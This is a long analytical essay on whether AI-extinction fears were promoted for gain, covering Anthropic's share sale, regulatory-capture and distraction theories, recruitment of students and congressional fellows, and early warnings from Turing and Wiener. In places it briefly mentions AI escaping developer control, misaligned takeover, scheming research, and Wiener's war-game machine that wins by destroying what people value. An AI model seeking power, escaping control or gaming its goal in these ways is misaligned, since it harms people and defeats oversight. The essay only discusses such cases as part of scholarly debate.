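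Torres says that a whistleblower at a public relations firm disclosed a budget of up to $10 million to promote MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. If so, donors were prepared to spend about as much on publicity for one book as the whole AI safety field spent in 2017. If Farquhar's figures for 2014 are roughly right, no one had that much money to promote *Superintelligence*.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. At that price, AsiaOne reports, the founders' pledge is worth $112 billion, about three times everything the Bull Moose Project had counted as pledged. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion, into a public benefit fund. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends.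 Stan notes that Berger's figure is a projection and depends on OpenAI selling shares too.

If AI safety received 12% of the founders' $112 billion, the same share it had of Open Philanthropy's grants up to 2024, it would get more than $13 billion. That is about 120 times what all grant-makers gave the field in 2024. Torres is therefore right that the sale could transform the movement's finances, even if much of the money goes elsewhere.

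The amount that will arrive, and what it will fund, are much less certain. The pledge's value will rise and fall with the share price, and many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Charities that work on extreme poverty and animal welfare also hope to receive some of the money, and at least one co-founder plans to donate to the Trump administration's savings scheme for children.

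The new donors may not want to fund the most alarming warnings, either. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that people who got rich from Anthropic will give little to groups that want the company to slow down or stop, such as PauseAI. No one would have to order this, because colleagues who read the same things and know the same people would tend to agree on what was worth funding. The post acknowledges that some employees may give to such groups anyway, as people at drug companies sometimes give to the industry's critics. Stan worries that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. If both are right, Torres could see effective altruism grow much richer while the people who most want to stop AI have to look for money elsewhere.

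## Did AI companies promote the danger for their own benefit?

Anthropic's founders became very rich while warning that AI might kill everyone, and many critics suspect that the warnings helped them do so. The critics describe three ways an AI company could benefit from fear of AI, and each implies different company behavior.

- Advertising: a machine that could wipe out humanity must be powerful, so investors and customers will want it. Companies should then warn loudest when they need money, and investors should pay more after hearing the warnings.
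- Distraction: people who are thinking about extinction have less attention for biased software or polluting data centres. Companies should bring up extinction when such harms are getting them into trouble, and concern about those harms should then fall.
- Regulatory capture: a government that believes AI is dangerous may trust only a few big firms to build it. Companies should lobby for rules that they can meet and smaller rivals can't.

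None of these motives can explain much of what happened before 2017. Musk, Altman and others founded OpenAI at the end of 2015, almost a year after the Puerto Rico meeting, and Anthropic started in 2021. Google and Facebook already made money from AI, but Larry Page and Mark Zuckerberg dismissed the danger. Companies' self-interest could have mattered much more after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, when AI risk was a recognised subject but most politicians had not yet taken it up.

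### What the founders said before they had companies

Scott Alexander, who answered Chiang in 2018, calls all three theories "clearly false" in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He argues that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb" and that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside, a claim that surveys of researchers can test. His most useful argument is that the leaders who now give these warnings were giving them before they had companies.

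His best example is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. On 27 October 2013, Amodei discussed strategy with Yudkowsky and others worried about superintelligence. The transcript is 62 pages long. Amodei had no job in the technology industry at the time, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed.

Amodei gives a slightly different account in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that he joined the field in 2014 because he hoped AI would speed up medical research, and that he quickly came to understand its risks. The transcript suggests he knew the argument about those risks before he joined. That supports critics who trace the fear to Yudkowsky's movement, but it counts strongly against the claim that Amodei made it up to sell a chatbot.

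Alexander also has evidence of what Amodei did out of customers' view. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, to advise the company on policy. According to a New Yorker article that Alexander quotes, Hedley proposed to OpenAI's executives that the laboratories avoid a catastrophic arms race by forming a coalition, which would eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. People at OpenAI therefore had quite different motives, and any theory that attributes a single motive to the company will be wrong about some of them.

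In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". David Sacks, the Trump adviser, suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). But Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up shares worth millions of dollars by leaving.

But a sincere belief can still serve an interest. In June 2015, while he was setting up OpenAI, Altman predicted that AI would probably destroy the world, but that people would build "great companies" first. Investors may also prefer founders who talk about enormously powerful machines. If they do, sincere believers will get the money and more sceptical founders won't, without anyone having to lie. Alexander's dates can't rule this out, because they show only that Amodei and Altman already held the belief,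 not why people with that belief ended up running the leading AI companies.

Some of the criticism doesn't depend on the executives lying. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball accuses the AI industry of cultivating a myth of super-smart men whose inventions no one else can understand. He thinks the myth has worked so well that the men now seem to believe it themselves.

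### Danger as advertising

The magazine Undark published a short version of the advertising argument: "Doomsaying is great marketing." On this view, businesses and schools that hear AI could end the human species will worry about being left behind, even if they don't worry much about dying.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) explains why investors in particular might respond to this kind of promotion. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints, but "deep hype" can sustain excitement and investment for years because its promise is too distant and vague for anyone to check. Venture capital firms are used to paying for such promises, since they fund companies that have no profits yet but might grow enormously. If a company also claims to be protecting humanity, its backers can present a gamble as an ethical duty. The study draws on statements and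 documents from leaders in the field, which are good evidence of how executives talk but can't show that this talk led investors to pay.

O'Sullivan thinks this way of talking explains why Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI, since normal measures of business hardly matter to a company that is building humanity's last invention. But Microsoft doesn't fit this explanation well, because its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". He presumably expected to make money from ordinary software.

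The journalist Garrison Lovely argues that if talk of extinction were good for technology companies, their leaders would be doing a lot of it, but most of them dismiss the danger or say little about it. In 2016, Zuckerberg called the fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. In 2018, Jeff Bezos said it was overhyped. In 2023, Jensen Huang compared AI to a microwave oven. His company, Nvidia, sells the chips that AI runs on and has perhaps gained more from the boom than any other company.

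Zuckerberg apparently took the same view in private. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, he invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook might harm the world. One would expect the head of a company to respond this way to claims that its product is dangerous.

Lovely's comparison is a better argument against an industry-wide plot to promote the danger than against the suspicion that OpenAI did so for its own benefit. Facebook and Amazon already had enormous revenues from other products. A new laboratory with nothing to sell has more to gain from a reputation for building dangerously powerful technology, and Lovely thinks OpenAI has benefited most from such hype.

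Altman's later statements fit that suspicion rather well. He became more optimistic about AI as OpenAI came closer to making money. In November 2023 he said he didn't think humanity would go extinct, and the only specific downside he named in his September 2024 essay on the future of AI was disruption to jobs. Lovely attributes this change to the pressure that investors, lawyers and regulators put on executives as their companies grow. Altman may also have changed his mind. But if commercial pressure can make an executive talk less about extinction, it could also have made him talk about it more a few years earlier.

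In September 2026, Altman, Amodei and Musk all called for AI development to slow down. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, notes that AI stocks fell in the following days, the opposite of what the advertising theory predicts. But a few days of share prices are weak evidence, and two months later investors still valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion.

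The best evidence that fear of AI is useful for business comes from Amodei. He writes that many people joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that he asks new employees to give this reason to the companies they turned down. He says customers sometimes respond similarly. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top", in which rivals have to copy good behaviour to compete. He is advertising Anthropic's caution rather than the danger, but that caution would matter little to a recruit who thought AI was harmless. He also writes that the strategy works better for the leading company. Someone who believes this has a moral reason to try to win, as a purely commercial executive would anyway.

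### Distraction from present harms

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month AI pause cited the 2021 "Stochastic Parrots" paper on the harms of language models. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes a reply from Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them and steered the discussion towards imaginary digital minds.

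Loi, Müller and Spielkamp explain why a company might welcome attention to the dangers of superintelligence in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (2025), a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated decision-making. The company keeps its profits if superintelligence stays under control, and if it doesn't, everyone may be dead and profits no longer matter. Either way, the risk costs the company nothing in the near term, while a law against discriminatory software could cost it money now. The argument leaves out the measures people propose against the danger, such as a pause on new models, which would hurt an AI company immediately.

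The same organisation's Nicolas Kayser-Bril compares AI companies to tobacco companies. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026), he recalls that cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives have found a new method by pointing to a much larger future danger. He admits that even the nuclear industry never tried this and always played down the risk of catastrophe.

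Kayser-Bril cites as evidence a change in what officials said. US government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 didn't list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In September 2023, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the one-sentence statement on extinction, and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. He writes that some months later she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

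That sequence suggests that the statement reached Europe's top politicians, but not that it caused the rest. The release of ChatGPT between the earlier documents and the speech could have changed officials' minds by itself. Kayser-Bril also includes the March 2023 pause letter in the strategy, because Musk and some other executives signed it and then didn't pause. But the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic didn't sign that letter, which is strange if it was part of their plan.

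Lennard doesn't think it matters what the executives believe, because talk of extinction is convenient for them either way. She finds the timing of the September 2026 warnings suspicious, since they came just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. Her observation about the timing is fair, but this opposition grew after more than a decade of public warnings about superintelligence, so such warnings can't have been a very effective distraction.

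*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested how such narratives affect ordinary people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read five news headlines with opening paragraphs about extinction, immediate harms or the benefits of AI, or to read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

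The table shows how the ratings of people who read about extinction differed from those of people who read nothing. An asterisk marks a difference that remained statistically significant after correction for the large number of tests.

| Rating | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
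| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Seriousness of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines about extinction made people somewhat more worried about it and, if anything, also made them think AI was more capable of immediate harm. The only result that supports the distraction theory is the 0.42-point fall in the second experiment, which narrowly missed statistical significance and disappeared in the larger third experiment. Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

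This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or job losses, but it can't show much about legislators or funders. A survey participant can rate two dangers highly without choosing between them, but a committee that spends a day on superintelligence can't spend that day on hiring software, and a foundation can't give the same dollar to two causes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people treat chatbots as human, likewise notes that the experiments leave open questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Five headlines are also much less exposure than years of news coverage. Hoes was suitably careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

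### Rules that favour the companies

Alexander calls regulatory capture the most popular of the three theories. Marc Andreessen gave it its best-known form in a 2023 essay for his investment firm, a16z, using an example common among economists. When the United States banned alcohol in the 1920s, Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers profited from it by selling alcohol illegally. In Andreessen's view, the Baptists of AI are sincere believers in the danger, and the bootleggers are companies that want protection from competition, along with researchers who earn a living from the fear. He argues that the bootleggers usually win, and writes that after the 2008 financial crisis, reformers wanted to break up the big banks, but the law Congress passed left them larger than ever.

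The theory is compatible with sincere warnings, so Alexander's evidence about dates doesn't refute it. Andreessen even accepts that the Baptists may sometimes be right. But his firm invests in AI companies and would profit if governments left them alone. Anyone who distrusts safety researchers because of their salaries should therefore distrust Andreessen too.

He sensibly advises people to judge the builders of AI by what they do rather than what they say. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that an agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability. That looks like regulatory capture, since OpenAI could afford the lawyers and a smaller competitor that reached the threshold might not. Yet in 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a bill, passed by California's legislature, to impose binding safety duties on the developers of the largest models. The simplest explanation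 is that they preferred no binding rules.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had so far campaigned for transparency laws, limits on exports of advanced chips and better data on jobs. He admitted that these were not enough, but said they had felt like all that was possible. The export limits fit the capture theory well because they hurt Chinese rivals. Amodei defends them by arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He may well believe that, but the limits benefit his company either way.

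In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. This went further than most of their employers had gone. Many such employees own shares in the companies and could lose money if progress slowed, so the letter is hard to explain as an attempt to make money.

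Amodei called for a slowdown in September. The following month, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. AI companies could pay the outside evaluators who inspect them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. The bill would also override some state laws.

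People who fear an AI catastrophe were among the angriest critics of Anthropic's leaked draft AI safety bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than a rival bill in Congress and thought it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put months-old proposals into legal language and didn't include everything the company wanted. In a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he said Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new to include. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company promised to revise the draft.

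The draft is good evidence that Anthropic asks for less regulation in private than its chief executive does in public, but weak evidence that the company spreads fear to keep competitors out. A company with that aim would have asked for stricter rules, and one that only wanted light regulation would do better to tell lawmakers that its product was safe.

Amodei published a more demanding plan on 30 November. He proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and measures to slow the most advanced development. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable.

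*AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". The plan is only an outline, so its effect on competition is hard to predict. A waiting period would slow the leading companies most and give others time to catch up, but a government that could block risky training might also keep a newcomer from overtaking Anthropic. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic, whereas one would expect the big laboratories to welcome a scheme designed to benefit them.

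Sacks has also asked why companies that want to slow down need the government's permission, as Bolt (2026) recounts in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*. The usual answer is that a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, the problem Hedley raised at OpenAI in 2017. This answer is reasonable, but it also suits Anthropic because it lets the company keep racing until everyone else agrees to stop. Anthropic has taken at least one step alone, by letting outside evaluators work inside the company.

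The symmetry test also applies to Sacks. The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, describes him in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) as a venture capitalist with extensive investments in AI and accuses him of steering policy to benefit the industry.

Some supporters of regulation also worry that AI companies will capture it. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no rules, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to write them. Josh Marshall, the founder of Talking Points Memo, has a similar concern. In *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, he found it bizarre that an industry would call its product inevitable and also say it may exterminate everyone within a few years. Two days later, in *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators*, he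 accepted that the risks might be real, but complained that he didn't know whom to trust about them. He added that a significant number of senior people in the industry had told him that the public should be making these decisions instead of them.

Even a company that sincerely fears catastrophe can choose which dangers the law should cover. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only over biological weapons, cyberattacks or an AI that escapes its developer's control. It could not block a hiring program for turning away thousands of Black applicants, however much harm that did. This exclusion is much closer to what Gebru and her co-authors worried about in 2023 than anything a survey of newspaper readers could measure. How much it would matter depends on which state laws the final bill overrides.

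## How did the movement recruit people and certify its own research?

Politicians depend on experts to judge what AI companies tell them. Some critics argue that a single movement trained many of those experts, pays for their work, and has its own members judge the quality of that work.

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, then at Princeton, made this argument most fully in "Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety", published in the journal First Monday in April 2024. They studied how people in AI safety build and maintain their community. In the summary of a talk at CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, Ahmed describes overlapping groups with roots in effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk. She says these groups have merged into one epistemic community, a network of people who share values, methods and standards for what counts as knowledge,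 and who advise policymakers.

Ahmed said on *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink that the research started from the grants of the FTX Future Fund, which gave away Sam Bankman-Fried's money until his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in 2022. Tracing one donor's grants is a good way to find a network, but it misses people who worry about the same danger without that donor's funding.

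### From moral beliefs to accepted knowledge

Ahmed and her colleagues studied four activities: career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that these activities reinforce one another and turn shared moral beliefs into claims that outsiders accept as expertise.

Career advice often comes from 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist service that ranks the world's problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. Someone who thinks preventing extinction matters more than almost anything, and that few people work on AI risk, will rank AI risk near the top. The service's job board lists places to work on it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government. A few years later, journalists may call the same person an expert on AI risk. Ahmed points out that the problem is no longer neglected, which ought to lower its rank.

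Recruits also bring in other recruits. *Why field builders need more skin in the game*, a LessWrong post, describes the "classic EA pyramid scheme argument" that people multiply their own impact by persuading others to join the field. The post objects that if everyone did this, nobody would be left to do the research.

Forum members comment and vote on each other's posts. The most selective forum, the AI Alignment Forum, admits people who have earned the trust of existing members, for example by posting good work on LessWrong, and a job in AI alignment isn't enough to get in. Existing members therefore decide whose work counts, as the editors of an academic journal do, but nobody outside the community appoints them.

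Forecasters have no past cases of human extinction from AI to calculate from, so they give personal estimates, which members of the movement call their "P(doom)". Once someone averages these estimates, others can cite the average as a finding, and a donor can multiply it by the number of lives at stake. But the result depends heavily on who gives the estimates. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which published its results in July 2023, AI specialists put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while generalists with excellent forecasting records put it at 0.38%.

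Much of the research starts from the belief that AGI could bring about a utopia if it shared human values. Researchers therefore try to work out what those values are, build them into a system, and test whether the system still follows them in new situations. Ahmed says many of them publish on forums without peer review and quickly build on each other's posts because the danger seems urgent. An idea can become standard this way before anyone who doubts the original premise has examined it.

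A donor who funds a prize chooses the question that all entrants spend time on, including those who lose. The winners also gain money and a reputation. The Future Fund, for example, paid for the Inverse Scaling Prize, which rewarded people for finding tasks that language models do worse at as they get larger. Its organisers included several researchers at New York University and two people with ties to Anthropic.

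Ahmed's description is persuasive, but little of it is specific to AI safety. She told Overthink that the movement uses philanthropies, think tanks and polls the way their designers intended, as other groups have always done. She also said that most of the people she interviewed were earnest, and that not all were effective altruists or longtermists.

### The clubs at Stanford

In July 2023, The Washington Post reported on how the movement recruited students at Stanford University. In 2018 Paul Edwards, who had spent decades studying nuclear war and climate change, helped the epidemiologist Steve Luby develop a first-year class on preventing human extinction. Edwards expected students to worry about AI surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons. He soon found that some worried more about AI becoming as smart as people and destroying humanity.

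Open Philanthropy gave more than $1.5 million to launch the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which supports student research, holds an annual conference and sponsors a student group. By 2023, AI safety groups had appeared on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe within a year and a half. A new Open Philanthropy fellowship paid undergraduate leaders as much as $80,000 a year. It also gave them $14,500 towards health insurance and a maximum of $100,000 for their group's expenses. The fellowship would have given a student who stopped believing in the danger a strong financial reason not to say so.

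The Post put the foundation's spending on this talent pipeline at nearly half a billion dollars. That figure is hard to reconcile with the survey of grant records, which found considerably less for all of the foundation's AI safety work by the end of 2024.

Gabriel Mukobi, who helped start Stanford's AI safety group in 2022, at first found it hard to believe that AI could wipe out humanity and was more concerned about animal welfare. He joined the university's effective altruism club, and by 2022 AI was improving so fast that the warnings seemed prescient to him. His change of mind fits the critics' explanation, since he met the arguments through the movement, but it also fits the ordinary one, that AI's progress persuaded him.

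Mukobi announced the group with a drawing of a tree, in which students in general were the soil and the group would "funnel" the most promising ones up through the trunk. Because some people thought the field disreputable, he wrote that the group would "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors". This is the most damaging detail in the story, because professors who knew a lot about AI and didn't share the group's concern were best able to find mistakes in its arguments.

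Edwards noticed that writers on the forums revised their research in response to comments, which served as a kind of peer review. He liked how readable the posts were, but said they bypassed experts and created "a kind of alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out".

But Luby and Edwards shared the same Open Philanthropy grants and came to different conclusions, so the money can't have bought both professors' opinions. Luby seemed to find the arguments persuasive and rearranged his lessons so that students would see the danger from AI as imminent. Edwards still thought climate change was the bigger threat, though he came to accept that there should be room to think about AI safety. The Post attributes this change to ChatGPT and the rapid release of new models.

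The university was also taking over some of the teaching. Mukobi's group had been running a student-led seminar for course credit. Edwards said that a new postdoctoral fellow would soon lead "a regular Stanford class" on alignment in the computer science department.

### Fellows in Washington

In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023), Politico found that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators closest to the majority leader on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licences for advanced AI, had a Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

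A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay such salaries, but Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight saw a conflict of interest, because fellows could help write laws that affect companies with ties to their funder. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and had a senior staff member on Anthropic's board. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that the fellows' focus on extinction would keep legislators from dealing with bias, misinformation and privacy.

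Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that the foundation had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. He said its 2017 grant to OpenAI was for safety work and gave it no stake in the company, and he called the idea that money motivated the foundation or its grantees "misguided". Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme had no particular policy goals and didn't screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. Politico then found a document from August 2022 in which Open Philanthropy wrote that the programme would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued "ideological diversity" and didn't expect fellows to hold any particular worldview.

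The article shows that the foundation bought access to legislators, but not that its fellows took over. Young's fellow mostly worked on biotechnology. Supporters and critics of the network agreed that it grew because Congress had few staff who understood technology. Other organisations, including TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for fellows in Congress.

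Congress's next steps are a better measure of influence. In May 2024 a bipartisan group of senators, including Heinrich, Rounds and Young, released its roadmap for AI policy. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, notes that the roadmap made headlines for its focus on innovation, although it also had a section on guarding against AI's risks. If the fellows were trying to put extinction at the top of the agenda, they had limited success with the senators they worked for.

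### How closed is the field?

Scientists in any young field train one another's students, review one another's papers and look for sympathetic donors, because hardly anyone else is interested. A closed community, unlike an ordinary young field, would avoid outside reviewers, suppress disagreement, or keep its conclusions regardless of the evidence.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that AI safety researchers have cut themselves off. Many of them live, work and date within small circles in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and a few donors with ties to effective altruism fund much of their research. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write machine learning papers,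 and were too busy. The same donors support Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, so its criticism is not what would be expected from its funder's interests.

Some reasons for avoiding journals are good. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, by which time AI has advanced. Peer review in computer science has also become so unreliable that a major conference had to condemn reviewers who have ChatGPT do their reviews. Machine learning researchers of every kind now post their papers online before peer review.

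In a study of conference papers, AI safety and AI ethics researchers both collaborated mostly within their own fields. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and looked at who wrote with whom. Among authors with at least two papers, 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' were with other ethics researchers. If this evidence shows that AI safety is closed, it shows nearly the same about AI ethics, the field many of AI safety's critics come from.

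The same collection includes 2,874 papers purely about safety, so much safety research does appear in established venues. But Roytburg and Miller identified papers by keywords and a language model's judgement, which probably let in many authors with no connection to effective altruism. They also left out forum posts. A reader who replied to Transformer said most participants in MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers, publish at main conferences. Another thought the criticism was a few years out of date because the field now recruits well beyond effective altruism.

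Publication doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked a result. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim, though nine discussed their own limitations. This was a small pilot in which one person coded the papers, and a new paper can't cite a replication if nobody has had time to attempt one. Navaie also didn't check ordinary machine learning papers in the same way, so the result can't show that alignment research does worse on this measure.

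*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, conducted for the research group FAR AI between March 2023 and February 2024. McLean found more opposition to the field's standard views than expected. Seven of the experts at least partly accepted the usual story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it.

The experts were often as harsh as the field's critics. Nine said the field relied too much on theoretical arguments like those of Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and eight said it was too insular. Five thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind existed. Daniel Filan, one of the experts, asked what people would think if environmentalists terrified of climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies. Adam Gleave, FAR AI's own founder, said the AI safety community had quite possibly harmed the world.

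Four of the experts thought that too many people in the field defer to a few leaders. To the extent that they do, their agreement isn't independent evidence of the danger.

McLean chose the experts partly for their diversity of opinion, which probably made the field look more divided than it is. All of them accepted, to some extent, that AI could be an existential risk. They disagreed about how a catastrophe would happen and what to do about it, but critics mainly want to know how the field treats someone who decides the danger is negligible.

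Open Philanthropy held a contest for essays that challenged its views on AI, and in 2023 it paid for a project that brought together 11 people who doubted the danger and 11 who were very worried about it. A closed community would be unlikely to spend money this way. But the contest's judges were the foundation's own employees, and one of the staff later said that the entries hadn't changed the judges' views very much. The objections may have been weak, or people who had built their careers on the danger may have been hard to persuade. We can't tell which from the contest, because the judges were assessing objections to their own views.

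Researchers in the field have changed their minds about much else. Early theorists expected an AI to reason its way to general intelligence from first principles. Jamie Bernardi, another of McLean's experts, pointed out that today's systems instead learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and suggested that if such a system did seek power, it might have learned to do so from people. Alex Turner said that Bostrom had been entirely mistaken about an inherent tendency of AI trained by reward. Evan Hubinger defended the old theoretical work by saying there were no capable models to experiment on at the time, but he now thinks the best research is all empirical.

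Researchers have changed their reasons for expecting a catastrophe but still expect one, which a critic could find suspicious. Changing reasons isn't always a fault, but the newer ones rest largely on experiments with current systems, and the results need careful interpretation. Transformer quotes a paper that compares research on "scheming" AI with work on ape language 50 years ago, when researchers read too much into their animals' behaviour. The paper takes the danger seriously and calls for better evidence of it.

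### Growth after 2015

The programs that recruited students and placed fellows began too late to explain how AI risk first gained recognition. Stanford's class on extinction dates from 2018, and the campus fellowships and Horizon came about four years later. They can't have influenced Horvitz, Selman or the other senior researchers who went to Puerto Rico in January 2015. According to Krueger, most academics considered alignment "very fringe" until quite recently, which suggests that the movement's efforts to certify its own work impressed few people outside it.

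LessWrong and a handful of institutes existed by then. The forum gave early believers an audience and introduced some capable newcomers, such as Leike, to the subject. The forum and the small donations of the same period help explain how a few people kept working on an unpopular idea for more than a decade, but not why established scientists began to listen.

The sociological account explains the years since then much better. Paid fellowships, training programmes and job boards are an obvious reason so many young researchers chose AI safety over other subjects and share so much vocabulary. But progress in AI also had a large effect. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in the three years after ChatGPT came out. Ahmed told Overthink that the subject would never have caught the public's attention without hundreds of millions of dollars in philanthropy. She also said that many sceptics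 on the edges of the community suddenly became worried when they saw what ChatGPT could do.

Mukobi's group gained from the same events. After Yoshua Bengio signed the letter calling for a pause in March 2023, Mukobi wrote to Stanford's student mailing lists that everyone was starting to notice the consequences of AI. In May, when Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI, Mukobi heard students discussing AI safety in the halls of the computer science building. Campus clubs did not recruit Bengio or Hinton, who had been eminent researchers for decades before the clubs existed.

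## Did researchers outside the movement take up the concern on their own?

The easiest way to apply the absence test is to look for people who worried about AI before there was a movement to recruit or pay them. In a 1951 lecture, the mathematician Alan Turing said that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In a BBC talk the same year, he said that even if people could keep the machines under control by turning off the power at strategic moments, our species would still feel greatly humbled.

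Norbert Wiener, a professor, explained the danger in more detail in the journal Science in 1960. He argued that a machine that learned strategy from war games would play to win by the rules of the game. If those rules left out something people cared about, it might win on points while destroying the country. Wiener also discussed a program that had learned to beat its author, Arthur Samuel of the computer company IBM, at draughts. Samuel dismissed the concern in the same journal that year, replying that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will of its own.

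I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, fits the critics' theory that hope and fear about AI go together. In 1965 he wrote that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and mentioned only in passing that it would have to be docile enough to tell us how to control it. Wiener doesn't fit the theory, because he didn't promise a paradise. He worried about present harms as well as distant ones, refusing to help with missile research after the war and warning a trade union leader that automation would throw people out of work.

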